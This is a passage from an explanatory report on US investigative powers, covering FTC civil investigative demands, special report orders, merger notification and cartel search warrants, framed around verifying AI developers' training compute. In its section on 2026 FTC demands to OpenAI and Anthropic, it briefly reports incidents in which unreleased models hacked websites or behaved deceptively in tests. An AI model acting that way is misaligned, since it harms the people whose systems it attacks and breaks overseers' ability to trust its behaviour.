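A company that objects to an FTC demand can petition to quash it. Under the U.S. Code, it must file within 20 days of receiving a CID, or before the response date if that is sooner, unless an FTC investigator extends the time in writing. Extensions can be long. NewsGuard, for example, filed its petition almost eight months after receiving its demand. While a petition is pending, the company must still comply on time with the parts of the demand it hasn't challenged.

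The full Commission decides the petition, so the company's first formal appeal goes to the body that authorized the demand. For example, the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which publishes treatment guidelines, petitioned against a January 2026 CID about possibly false claims for the treatment of minors. The FTC's chairman, one of only two commissioners at the time, wrote the decision rejecting it (Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*). The FTC also publishes petitions and its rulings on them, apart from confidential details, which gives a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet a reason not to file.

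The Antitrust Civil Process Act sets the same basic 20-day limit for petitions challenging the Division's CIDs, but these petitions go to a federal district court. A judge considers the company's objections before the company has to produce the material it has challenged.

If a company loses before the FTC and still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a district court to enforce the demand, and the court applies the *Morton Salt* test. The judge usually assesses relevance against the Commission's resolution, so a broadly worded resolution makes a demand harder to resist. The company can also argue that compliance would be too burdensome, but courts expect it to show serious disruption to its normal business.

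If the judge orders compliance, the company can appeal. It risks contempt of court, which can bring heavy fines, only if it disobeys the order. No fines build up during the months of refusal before the order, whereas the European Commission can impose daily payments on a company that resists an inspection. A determined company can therefore use the procedure to delay.

Several cases show how long the delay can be:

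- *FTC v. Church & Dwight*. In June 2009 the FTC sent a subpoena and a CID to the maker of Trojan condoms, in an investigation of its sales practices. The company blacked out information about its other products. The D.C. Circuit ordered it to hand over the full documents in December 2011, two and a half years after the demands.
- *FTC v. Boehringer Ingelheim*. The FTC sent the drug company a subpoena in February 2009 about a patent settlement with a generic manufacturer. They argued over which business analyses counted as confidential legal advice until June 2018, when the D.C. Circuit ruled for the company.
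- *National Association of Realtors v. United States*. The Antitrust Division issued a CID in July 2021. The association's challenge ended in January 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

These disputes reached an appeals court, so they lasted much longer than most. Companies usually cooperate, partly because they want to persuade the agency to drop the matter. But a developer that stood to gain by hiding a compute figure until its model was released would have less reason to cooperate. Even the shortest of these delays would exceed the time between several generations of AI models.

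### The 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is now using CIDs against two leading AI developers. It opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that an FTC official confirmed the inquiry on September 30, and that it also covers METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FTC investigations are normally secret, but the FTC allows itself to identify one when it thinks doing so is in the public interest.

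On October 14 the FTC sent CIDs to both companies. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). In some of the incidents, unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC also planned to send demands to third parties, which it can do without suspecting them of wrongdoing.

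News reports called the documents subpoenas, but the FTC was looking into possible consumer protection violations, for which it can use only CIDs. That focus also helps to explain the reported list of subjects, which did not include training compute. A security failure may be an unfair practice under the FTC Act if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC can also bring a deception case if a company's claims were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. With both the marketing materials and the incident records, the staff can compare what a company told its customers with what it knew.

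OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the companies received the demands the day the FTC sent them, they had until November 3 at the latest to file a petition to quash, unless FTC staff extended the deadline.

Twelve days after the first demands, the FTC sent others requiring Anthropic executives to testify. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Investigators often prefer to read a company's documents before questioning its executives, so the second demands came quickly, although the hearings may have been set for much later.

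Anthropic was presenting its planned stock market listing to investors the same day, and warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. For a company about to sell shares, such a warning may create more pressure to settle than a contempt fine that could be years away.

### Special report orders

Special report orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act can cover a company's business and its relations with other companies. Because the FTC does not need to suspect a violation, it can use these orders for broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose.

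Enforcement also works differently. The daily penalty starts 30 days after the FTC sends a notice of default. The FTC can sue to collect it and can also seek a court order to comply. Inflation adjustments had raised the penalty from $100 a day at the time of *Morton Salt* to about $700 by 2025. At that rate, a company that refused to comply for a year would owe about $250,000. That would do little to deter a company that spends billions on computing, so a court order backed by contempt would be the stronger threat.

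Section 10 of the FTC Act makes it a crime to willfully put a false statement of fact in a required report, and a person who does so faces up to three years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew a reported figure was wrong, which would be difficult if the company had merely chosen a favorable way of counting.

The FTC has used Section 6(b) twice in recent years to study AI companies. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. It asked about the terms and purpose of the deals, the partners' influence on product releases and company decisions, and competition for the resources needed to build AI. The companies had 45 days to answer, and the FTC published a staff report on January 17, 2025. According to the report, the deals gave cloud companies rights to a share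 of developers' revenue and required developers to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The study covered the deals through which developers get computing power, but it did not audit how much computing power they had used to train each model.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they made money from users' engagement, tested for harm before and after release, enforced age limits, and used personal information from conversations. The companies again had 45 days to answer.

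Section 6(b) sets no deadline for the FTC to publish its findings, and some studies take much longer than the one on AI partnerships. In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to report on their use of personal data, but it did not publish its findings until September 2024. A verifier would not have to wait for a published study, because it could read the companies' answers as soon as they arrived, as the FTC can. Checking whether the answers were true would take longer.

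Special reports can also cover a much larger group. In the 1970s the FTC ordered about 450 big manufacturers to report their finances separately for each line of business. Companies challenged the orders, but the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 1978. The FTC can therefore collect the same figures from many companies without accusing any of them, although such a large survey would now require clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

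That law requires an agency to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions within a year. The agency first publishes the proposal and takes public comments for 60 days, and OMB then has up to 60 days for its review. The FTC's study of companies that make money by asserting patents took almost a year to get approval, from the first proposal in September 2013 to August 2014. The FTC published the findings in October 2016.

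The law probably explains why FTC studies so often have fewer than ten recipients. The FTC sent five orders on AI partnerships, seven on chatbots and nine on social media. A study of the largest AI developers might also have fewer than ten recipients, but OMB's rules presume that a survey of all or most of an industry involves at least ten companies, even if the agency writes to fewer. The FTC would have to rebut this presumption or get clearance. Without a required clearance, it could not penalize a company for failing to answer. As an independent commission, the FTC can override OMB's disapproval by majority vote, but it still has to apply for clearance first.

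Antitrust and consumer protection CIDs are exempt from this requirement, as are investigations of specific companies. The FTC could use Section 6(b) to survey how developers count their compute, but if it suspected a developer of deceiving customers, it would have to send that company a CID.

### Reopened investigations and claims of retaliation

Two recent lines of cases have tested limits that the older decisions on scope and relevance largely did not settle. The first concerned whether the Antitrust Division could reopen an investigation after telling the company it was closed. In the second, companies and nonprofits accused the FTC of investigating them because of what they had said.

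The National Association of Realtors, the largest American trade group for real estate agents, settled with the Division in November 2020. The Division had been investigating two rules for the databases where brokers list homes. One required the seller's broker to offer a commission to the buyer's broker, and the other required brokers to list a home soon after they began to advertise it. As part of the deal, the Division sent a letter confirming that it had closed its investigation of these rules and that the association did not have to answer two outstanding CIDs.

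In July 2021, under a new administration, the Division withdrew from the settlement and issued a new CID that again covered the two rules. The association argued that a promise to close an investigation was worth little if the government could reopen it a few months later. A district judge agreed in January 2023 and set the CID aside. The D.C. Circuit reversed by two votes to one in April 2024, holding that the Division's promise to close the investigation did not bar it from reopening the investigation later. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2025, which left that ruling in place.

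After this decision, a company negotiating an end to an inquiry should assume that the Division can investigate again unless the agreement clearly rules that out. Being able to reopen an inquiry is useful to the agency, because a developer's compute figures might look satisfactory one year and doubtful the next.

Recipients have done better with retaliation claims. In November 2023, Media Matters reported that advertisements from major brands appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Several companies paused their advertising, and the FTC later investigated whether Media Matters had illegally colluded with advertisers. The group sued the FTC in June 2025, without waiting for the agency to go to court. It won a preliminary injunction in August, when District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found a "straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the U.S. Press Freedom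 Tracker.

In October 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the injunction while the FTC appealed. Two judges noted that the demand did not state which law Media Matters might have broken or what conduct the FTC was investigating, although the statute requires both. They left open whether the FTC could still prove that it would have sent the same demand even without any wish to retaliate.

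The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, telling the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issue. The following month, Media Matters dropped its case after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory", but because the FTC abandoned its appeal, the D.C. Circuit never issued a final ruling that would bind the FTC in later cases.

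In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center that had challenged a state's subpoena. Media Matters argued that the decision confirmed that courts can block an FTC demand before the agency tries to enforce it (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). This would be an important change, because courts have traditionally told recipients to wait and raise their objections when the government sues, as the Supreme Court did for FTC report orders in *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927).

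A few days later, District Judge James Boasberg relied on *First Choice* in a case brought by WPATH. He found that the demand for internal discussions was discouraging members from speaking freely, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *andrew ferguson*, a collection of articles sharply critical of the FTC's chairman. He granted injunctions to WPATH and the Endocrine Society, another medical group, finding that both were likely to succeed on their retaliation claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026).

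Blocking a demand does not necessarily stop the agency. In June 2026 the FTC and four states sued WPATH in Texas. The FTC's *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) argues that the Washington court had not barred the FTC from continuing to investigate WPATH's Texas entity or from filing suit.

The courts have not settled how far these claims can go. The D.C. Circuit heard arguments in October 2026 about the harm that an FTC investigation and a merger settlement had caused NewsGuard, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, revived a Justice Department subpoena for patient data from a provider of gender-affirming care. The provider had not met its "heavy burden" of proving an improper purpose, according to Mealey's *Split 9th Circuit Gives DOJ Win In Gender-Affirming Care Subpoena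 Dispute* (2026). That was not an antitrust case, but the provider made a similar argument about the government's motive.

An AI developer could make the same argument if officials had attacked it for its political statements. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. But retaliation would be harder to prove if the agency was responding to known security incidents or had sent the same questions to every developer above a compute threshold. The successful plaintiffs so far have been nonprofits whose research or published views were at the center of the inquiry.

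### Who can see the answers

Companies hand over trade secrets more readily if they trust the agency to protect them. Under Section 21 of the FTC Act, the FTC generally cannot show CID material to outsiders without the company's consent. The Antitrust Civil Process Act has a similar rule for the Division. Both laws also exempt CID material from the Freedom of Information Act, so competitors and journalists cannot obtain it through public records requests.

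Exceptions for government use allow the Division to give CID material to the FTC for the FTC's own investigations, and to use it in court or before a grand jury. Evidence can therefore move from a civil inquiry to a criminal one much more easily than in the other direction. The FTC can share confidential material with other federal and state law enforcement agencies if they promise to protect it. It can also use its investigative powers to gather evidence for foreign agencies under certain agreements and laws.

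For special reports, the protection depends mainly on the kind of information. The FTC can publish findings when this serves the public interest, but it cannot reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Before disclosing anything a company marked as confidential, it must normally give the company ten days' notice, so that the company can ask a court to block the disclosure. A regulator could probably publish how developers as a group count their training runs more easily than it could publish the exact compute used for one unreleased model.

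Congress can get CID material that the public cannot, because neither confidentiality law prevents the agencies from giving it to either chamber or to an authorized committee. When Congress asks the FTC for information that a company marked as confidential, the FTC must notify the company immediately, but the Division's statute does not require such a notice. A developer that gave its training records to either agency could therefore not be sure that they would stay confidential, since a congressional committee might obtain them and make them public.

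## Merger notification and second requests

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), the parties to a large merger or acquisition may not complete the deal until they have notified both agencies and waited. If the agency reviewing the deal sends a second request, the wait continues until they have answered it. The agency seldom needs a court order to get its answers, because the companies want to complete the deal. A company that fights a subpoena or a CID usually has less to lose by stalling, since it can carry on with its business in the meantime.

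Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act because companies often completed mergers before the agencies had time to study them. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, consumers were harmed during the long lawsuits that followed. Even when an agency could prove that a merger was unlawful, the courts' usual principles often kept a judge from undoing it.

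This pressure works only if the government can delay something the company wants. An AI developer whose compute figures are in doubt may have no deal pending, so a verifier would need a substitute, such as a waiting period before a large training run.

### From filing to closing

The statutory ban, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a*, covers direct and indirect purchases of shares or assets. Whether the parties have to file depends on the size of the deal and, in some cases, the size of the companies. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year. In February 2025 it raised the main one, for deal value, from $119.5 million to $126.4 million. Some kinds of acquisition are exempt because they seldom raise antitrust concerns. The agencies can also investigate smaller deals, but the companies don't have to report them or wait to close.

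In most deals, the buyer and the seller each send both agencies a form describing the transaction and their industries and businesses. They also attach certain documents about the deal, including studies and presentations in which their executives or directors assessed its effect on competition and market shares. These can be more revealing than the form, since the companies usually wrote them to decide whether to do the deal. A representative of each company certifies that its filing is true and complete.

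The parties then wait 30 days, or 15 days for a sale in bankruptcy or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. Both agencies review the filing. If either wants to investigate, they use the clearance process to decide which one will. During the waiting period, the staff can ask the companies for more information, but the companies do not have to provide it.

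The parties can ask the agencies to end the wait early. From 2016 to 2019, the agencies granted between 1,100 and 1,220 such requests a year, roughly three-quarters or more of those they received. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and resumed it when a new form took effect in February 2025, according to the National Law Review (2024). In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, they granted 265 of 911 requests.

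The buyer can also extend the wait without a second request. If the staff are close to a decision on day 30, it can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which starts a new 30-day period. Lawyers call this "pull and refile", and many buyers prefer the extra month to the risk of a second request. The buyer has to certify the filing again and update the attached documents (FTC, 2025). If it refiles within two business days, it does not pay a second fee, but it can use this option only once.

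The agency can issue a second request only before the initial waiting period ends. It sends one to each party, requiring documents, data and written answers. It can also send CIDs to customers and competitors, whose records help it check what the parties say. The parties negotiate over custodians and date ranges much as they would with a CID, but they are usually in more of a hurry than the agency.

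After answering a second request, a party certifies that it has substantially complied. It may leave some items unanswered if it explains why. Once both parties have complied, the agency has another 30 days to review the deal, or 10 days after the buyer's compliance in a bankruptcy sale or cash tender offer. If the agency believes a party has left out too much, it can ask a federal district court to order a fuller answer. If the court agrees, it must extend the waiting period until the party has substantially complied, except in some tender offers where only the target company has fallen short.

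If the agency does nothing by the end of the final period, the parties may close. The agency can still sue them later, because letting the period expire is not approval. To stop the deal before it closes, the agency normally needs an injunction. In August 2025, for example, the FTC challenged a $945 million deal by Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company, to buy JenaValve Technology. The two companies were running the only clinical trials of a certain kind of heart valve device. After a hearing of several days, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction, and the companies dropped the deal.

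### How many deals reach each stage

Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. The agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of these, a count that excludes incomplete filings and other ineligible transactions. The FTC or the Antitrust Division obtained clearance to open an initial investigation in 189 of the eligible transactions, or about 9.7%. The FTC issued second requests in 20 deals and the Antitrust Division in 21, together 2.1% of eligible transactions.

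The agencies are much more likely to investigate very large deals. They opened initial investigations into 10 of the 19 transactions worth more than $10 billion, and issued second requests in four of them. Only four of the 41 second requests concerned deals worth less than $300 million.

The agencies also took 18 enforcement actions against mergers during the year. They sued over five deals without first reaching a settlement and settled five others. The parties abandoned four more before any lawsuit and restructured another four after the Division raised concerns. A settlement usually requires the companies to sell part of the business, and may let the government inspect their records to check compliance.

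Two of the 18 actions concerned deals that the companies had not reported under the HSR Act, which leaves 16 to compare with the 41 second requests. Even this comparison is approximate, because the agencies counted actions by the date they first became public, and some may have arisen from filings in the previous fiscal year.

Enforcement was heavier in fiscal 2024, with 59 second requests and 32 actions, but settlements were rarer. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*, from the law firm Skadden, counts two settlements in fiscal 2024 and seven in fiscal 2025, including cases that the Division settled after suing.

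Companies probably reported more deals in fiscal 2026. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, put the preliminary total at 2,555. The preliminary total for fiscal 2025 was about 4.5% too high, and a similar correction would lower the 2026 figure to about 2,440.

### Timing agreements and a sample timetable

The agency is also under pressure in the final 30 days, because it may have to study millions of documents and decide whether to sue before the period ends. It therefore often negotiates a timing agreement, in which the parties promise to wait longer than 30 days after complying before they close the deal. In return, the agency may limit the number of custodians, the date range or the number of depositions.

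According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* (2026), many companies had come to find negotiating this bargain so burdensome that they answered the full second request without an agreement, which left the agency only its 30 days.

On July 23, 2026, the Division responded with a new model agreement that offers an optional fast track. The Division selects the documents and data most likely to settle its concerns, and the parties hand these over first. Only once both parties have completed and certified this priority material does the Division have to offer a meeting with its leadership within 21 days. Within 14 days of the meeting, it tells the parties whether it will close the investigation, narrow the request or require full compliance. The model sets no deadline for completing and certifying the priority material.

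If the investigation continues, the model requires the parties to wait 60 days after substantial compliance, down from 90 in the previous version. They must also promise that if the Division sues, they will not close until 10 days after the court's final judgment, so the Division does not need an emergency order to keep the deal on hold. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the FTC has used similar "quick look" reviews but has not announced a formal fast track.

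Reviews were already getting shorter when the Division published the model. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that second request investigations ending in the first half of 2026 took 9.1 months on average, with 8.0 at the Division and 10.4 at the FTC. The law firm collected these figures from agency announcements and the companies' disclosures. Its breakdown of outcomes for the half-year covers only 16 investigations, so one or two unusual cases could change the averages considerably.

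The table applies the Division's 8.0-month average to a hypothetical $2 billion deal. It assumes that the 8.0 months run from the announcement and that the companies sign the Division's model agreement but do not use the fast track.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | The companies sign and announce the deal |
| January 13 | Both companies file, and the 30-day wait begins |
| February 12 | The buyer withdraws its filing on the last day |
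| February 16 | The buyer refiles, and a new 30-day wait begins |
| March 18 | The Division issues second requests on the last day |
| May 18 | Deadline for certain detailed data, 45 days before certification |
| June 2 | Deadline for all documents that do not need a privilege review |
| July 2 | Both companies certify substantial compliance |
| August 2 | The statutory waiting period ends, but the companies have promised to wait longer |
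| August 17 | The companies give the required 14 days' notice that they plan to close |
| August 31 | First day on which they may close |

The three and a half months between the second request and certification are a guess, chosen to bring the total to about eight months. Companies with well-organized records could comply sooner. On the fast track, if both companies completed the priority production by April 30, the Division would have to offer a meeting by May 21 and announce its next step by June 4. The companies might then be able to close five months after signing.

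An FTC review of average length would end in mid-November. If the Antitrust Division sued at the end of August, the case could last until early 2028. In the previous volume of its series, from January 2026, Akin Gump advised companies to allow 10 to 12 months for the investigation and another five to seven months for a court fight.

On December 2, 2026, the FTC and several states sued to stop Cintas, a uniform supplier, from buying its rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion. Robinson reports that both companies had certified substantial compliance two months earlier. They had presumably agreed to wait, since the statute alone would have let them close 30 days after certifying.

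### False filings and early closings

The agencies rely on the companies to file and to attach the right documents. Anyone who fails to comply with the notification and waiting rules is liable for a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day. That maximum was set in January 2025, and the law firm Akerman (2026) still gave that figure after a settlement in August 2026. A year-long violation can therefore cost more than $19 million, compared with about $250,000 for ignoring an FTC special report order. The government has to go to court to collect the penalty.

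To find deals that companies should have reported, the agencies follow the news and trade publications. Competitors, customers and suppliers also alert them, and sometimes the parties report themselves. In fiscal 2025 the agencies received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed. They generally do not seek a penalty for a first, accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly and gives an acceptable explanation.

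Several recent cases show what the agencies do penalize:

- *Ryan Cohen*. The chief executive of GameStop bought shares in the bank Wells Fargo without filing. Purchases made only as an investment can be exempt, but the complaint alleged that Cohen intended to influence the bank's business decisions. Cohen agreed to pay $985,320, and the court entered the judgment in May 2025.
- *XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy*. The FTC alleged that EP let the other two companies take over significant parts of its daily operations before Verdun's $1.4 billion purchase closed. Lawyers call this "gun jumping". The three agreed to pay $5.6 million, in a judgment that the court entered in February 2026.
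- *Amedisys*. The Antitrust Division alleged that this home health company had falsely certified that its response to document requests was complete. The requests were part of the review of its $3.3 billion sale to UnitedHealth. Amedisys agreed to pay $1.1 million in a settlement that the court approved in December 2025.

The $1.1 million penalty was about 0.03% of the value of the Amedisys deal, so a larger company could treat one of that size as a minor expense. The FTC obtained a combined $12 million from Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech in 2026, according to White & Case's *HSR compliance* (2026). According to Akerman, the record at the time was $12 million, reached in July.

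The record stood only until August 26, 2026, when the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million. The Division had alleged violations in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. KKR altered documents in its filings for eight deals, left out required documents for 10, and did not file at all for two, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). Some deals fell into more than one group. The maximum penalty would have exceeded $650 million.

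KKR disputes how the department described its conduct and has admitted no wrongdoing, according to MLex's *KKR to pay record $250M fine to US DOJ* (2026). It had earlier argued in court that the government was trying to use the lawsuit to expand the filing requirements, Koenig reported in *KKR Says DOJ Merger Notice Suit Rewrites HSR Act* (2025). The settlement still faced a court deadline on December 22, 2026.

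The Division sued KKR in January 2025, about three years after many of the filings. If the allegations are right, the documents got through the initial review without anyone stopping the deals. An official who has never seen the original presentation may not notice that it was edited, and the agency may discover the change only if the original turns up later in someone else's files. A large penalty can discourage companies from altering documents, but it does not help the agency spot an altered page within 30 days.

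### The expanded form of 2025

The FTC (2024) issued a rule that required more material with each initial merger filing, saying that the agencies needed it to decide whether to send a second request. The new form took effect on February 10, 2025, and required the parties to explain more about the deal, the structure of the companies involved and the markets in which they competed. According to Akin Gump, the time that merger agreements allowed for filing rose from 5–10 business days to about 15–30.

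A federal district court in Texas struck down the rule on February 12, 2026, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not shown that the rule's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). The FTC estimated that the new form cost about three times as much to complete as the old one. The court also found that the FTC had not linked weaknesses in the old form to any failure to detect illegal mergers.

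The Fifth Circuit paused the ruling for a month but refused on March 19 to suspend it for the rest of the appeal, so the form that companies used before February 2025 applies again. The FTC (2026) says companies may still use the longer form. A company expecting questions about its deal might choose it to give the staff a fuller picture from the start.

The longer form may return in a revised version. The agencies consider the nearly 50-year-old form inadequate for modern mergers, and in March 2026 they asked the public how to improve the longer one. On May 26 the Fifth Circuit agreed to pause the appeal while the FTC considered changes. The FTC was aiming to publish any proposal by the end of 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026).

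### Costs and bargaining power

The most commonly cited estimate, from the FTC, is that a second request costs an average of $4.3 million and adds 7.9 months. Greenberg Traurig reports these figures from the February 2026 ruling on the merger notification form, but the underlying data may be considerably older. The added time is roughly consistent with Akin Gump's more recent average of 9.1 months for a whole review. Morrison Foerster, also writing in 2026, says a production may involve millions of documents, but that is not an average.

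The longer form would have spread its cost over many more deals than second requests do. Using the FTC's figures, the court estimated that the form would have cost about $139.3 million for the 3,514 filings of fiscal 2023, or about $40,000 each. If the $4.3 million estimate is a cost per deal, the 41 second requests of fiscal 2025 cost the companies about $176 million. On that reading, the form would have cost filers about four-fifths as much as all the second requests, and most of the money would have come from companies whose deals had raised no suspicion.

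That was one of the court's main objections. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the court noted that the FTC investigates only about 8% of reported mergers, so the other 92% of filers would have paid more for no benefit. This objection is less convincing than it sounds, because the agencies can't know which deals are harmless until they have looked at the filings. The court also pointed to a lack of evidence that the old form had let illegal mergers through, which is harder to answer.

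The agencies also issue second requests for many deals that they take no action against. In Akin Gump's data for 2025, 61% of the publicly disclosed investigations ended without a statement from the agency, and most of those deals closed. Not all of these deals were necessarily harmless, since some companies sell a business or change the terms without a formal settlement. But a company that changed nothing would still have paid for the review and had its deal delayed by most of a year.

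The other common complaint is that delay gives the agencies bargaining power even when their case is weak. Financing can expire, and the merger agreement may let either side walk away after a set date. In 13 of the 18 actions in fiscal 2025, the companies settled, restructured or gave up the deal without contesting a lawsuit, so no judge ruled on a disputed case.

In March 2025, for example, the FTC sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR, which owned the medical device coatings maker Biocoat, from buying Surmodics, another coatings maker. The FTC lost in court, but the lawsuit had prompted the companies to sell part of Biocoat's coatings business. In their report, the agencies count this as a better result for consumers than no action. A critic could object that the companies gave up part of a business even though the FTC lost.

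The agencies respond that they need to see a deal before it closes because undoing it afterwards is difficult. They add that when companies abandon a harmful deal early, both sides save the cost of a trial. On the burden, DOJ's *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* presents the Division's fast track as a way to lower costs without weakening investigations. The Division will still require full compliance when it needs broader information.

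The fast track may save companies less than the Division hopes. The Division alone decides whether the priority documents are enough, and a company that stopped other work while waiting could lose another five weeks. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests companies consider preparing for full compliance at the same time, which would mean paying for at least part of the work the fast track is meant to spare them.

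## Search warrants and grand juries in cartel cases

A cartel usually has no pending deal for the government to delay, and its members often know they are breaking the law, so a written demand gives them time to delete emails and agree on a story. The Antitrust Division can avoid this with a search warrant, but it first has to gather enough evidence, without alerting the suspects, to persuade a judge.

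The 2008 *Antitrust Division Manual, Fourth Edition* is still the fullest public guide to the Division's practice, and the US Department of Justice was revising it in 2025. The Constitution and the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure still govern most of what it describes, but some of the rules have changed since 2008.

### Building probable cause in secret

To get a warrant, the Division needs probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime and that evidence of it is at the place agents want to search. It does not have to show that the company would otherwise hide or destroy evidence. The standard is the same for price fixing as for any other federal crime.

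The Justice Department advised staff who did not yet have probable cause to consider establishing it before taking any step that would make the investigation public.

The best source is often another member of the cartel. Under its leniency policy, the Division promises not to prosecute the first member to report and cooperate. A company that applies for leniency can hand over its emails and have its employees describe the meetings. Employees of a company that has not confessed can also become informants.

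An informant can record conversations with other cartel members without a warrant, because federal law requires the consent of only one person in the conversation. Mark Whitacre, an executive at the agricultural company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), worked with the FBI for more than two years in the early 1990s, secretly recording meetings with rival makers of lysine, an animal feed additive. In June 1995 agents searched ADM's headquarters in Decatur, Illinois. ADM pleaded guilty the next year and paid a $100 million fine for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid. A jury later convicted three of its executives, including Whitacre, who had lost his immunity because he had stolen from the company.

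Investigators need a wiretap order to listen to a conversation when no participant has consented. Congress authorized these orders for Sherman Act crimes in 2006. A judge must find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous, and each order lasts at most 30 days. Recording with a participant's consent is much simpler, but it requires a cooperating member whom the rest of the cartel still trusts.

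Prosecutors can also subpoena phone and bank records without going to the suspect. According to the Justice Department, phone companies do not have to tell a customer about such a subpoena, and banks will typically agree to keep it secret for a set time. Phone records can show that two sales managers spoke the night before both companies raised their prices, but not what they said.

The same methods could support a search of an AI developer if an employee reported that managers had knowingly given a federal agency a false compute figure, since such a lie can be a crime. But an outside estimate alone would probably not be enough, since the developer might have counted compute differently.

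### From the affidavit to the search

The evidence goes into an affidavit, a sworn statement that accompanies the warrant application. The affidavit can consist entirely of hearsay if the source is reliable, so an agent can repeat what an informant said without the informant appearing before the judge. The information must not be too old, but there is no fixed age limit. At the Division, the chief of the section or field office approves the application.

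The application then goes to a magistrate judge in the district where the premises are. The Division files the affidavit under seal, so the company sees the warrant but not the evidence behind it or the informant's name.

The warrant must identify the suspected crime, the exact place to search and the items to seize. Lawyers call this requirement "particularity". For business records, the warrant can usually describe types of record that the company would normally keep at that address. A warrant in a price-fixing case might cover communications with three named competitors about the price of one product since 2022, but it could not simply cover every document in the building.

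Since December 2009, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has given agents up to 14 days to carry out a warrant, up from ten when the manual appeared. They must normally search between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the Justice Department said the Division would rarely ask to search at night.

FBI agents usually carry out the search, sometimes with agents from other agencies. The Division's lawyers stay away but remain available by phone. One likely reason is that a prosecutor who saw the search could become a witness in the case.

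The law firm Perkins Coie advises companies not to argue if agents ask to go beyond the warrant. Companies should say that they are allowing the search under protest, which preserves their right to challenge it later. The firm also recommends sending home employees the company does not need on site, because agents may question anyone there.

Investigators often question executives elsewhere on the same day. Unannounced visits to homes and workplaces are very common, according to *Responding to the Initiation of the Investigation*, a guide for companies' lawyers. Employees do not have to answer, but those who do must tell the truth, as Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) notes. A company's lawyers can explain the right not to answer, but they risk an obstruction charge if they discourage employees from cooperating.

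As the search ends, the agents serve the company with a grand jury subpoena. It covers the documents described in the warrant and any others that the grand jury needs. The company then has to look for relevant records that the agents missed or that were at other addresses.

#### Computers and cloud storage

Agents rarely have time to read a company's files on site. Rule 41 lets them seize or copy whole drives and look for the relevant files later. The 14-day limit for executing a warrant applies only to the seizure or copying, so the review can take much longer.

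The government can therefore end up holding much material that the warrant does not cover. In 2003, Army investigators copied the computers of an accountant, Stavros Ganias, while investigating two of his clients. They still had the copies in 2006, when they got a new warrant to search them for evidence against Ganias himself. A Second Circuit panel held in 2014 that keeping the unrelated files for so long had violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2016, the full court upheld his conviction because the investigators had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they had violated the Fourth Amendment.

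If the files are on a cloud company's servers, investigators can serve a warrant on that company, which finds the data and hands it over. A judge can forbid the company to tell its customer. Since 2018, US law has required providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they store abroad. Investigators can therefore get some evidence they would miss at the suspect's office, without visiting the premises.

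#### Confidential legal advice

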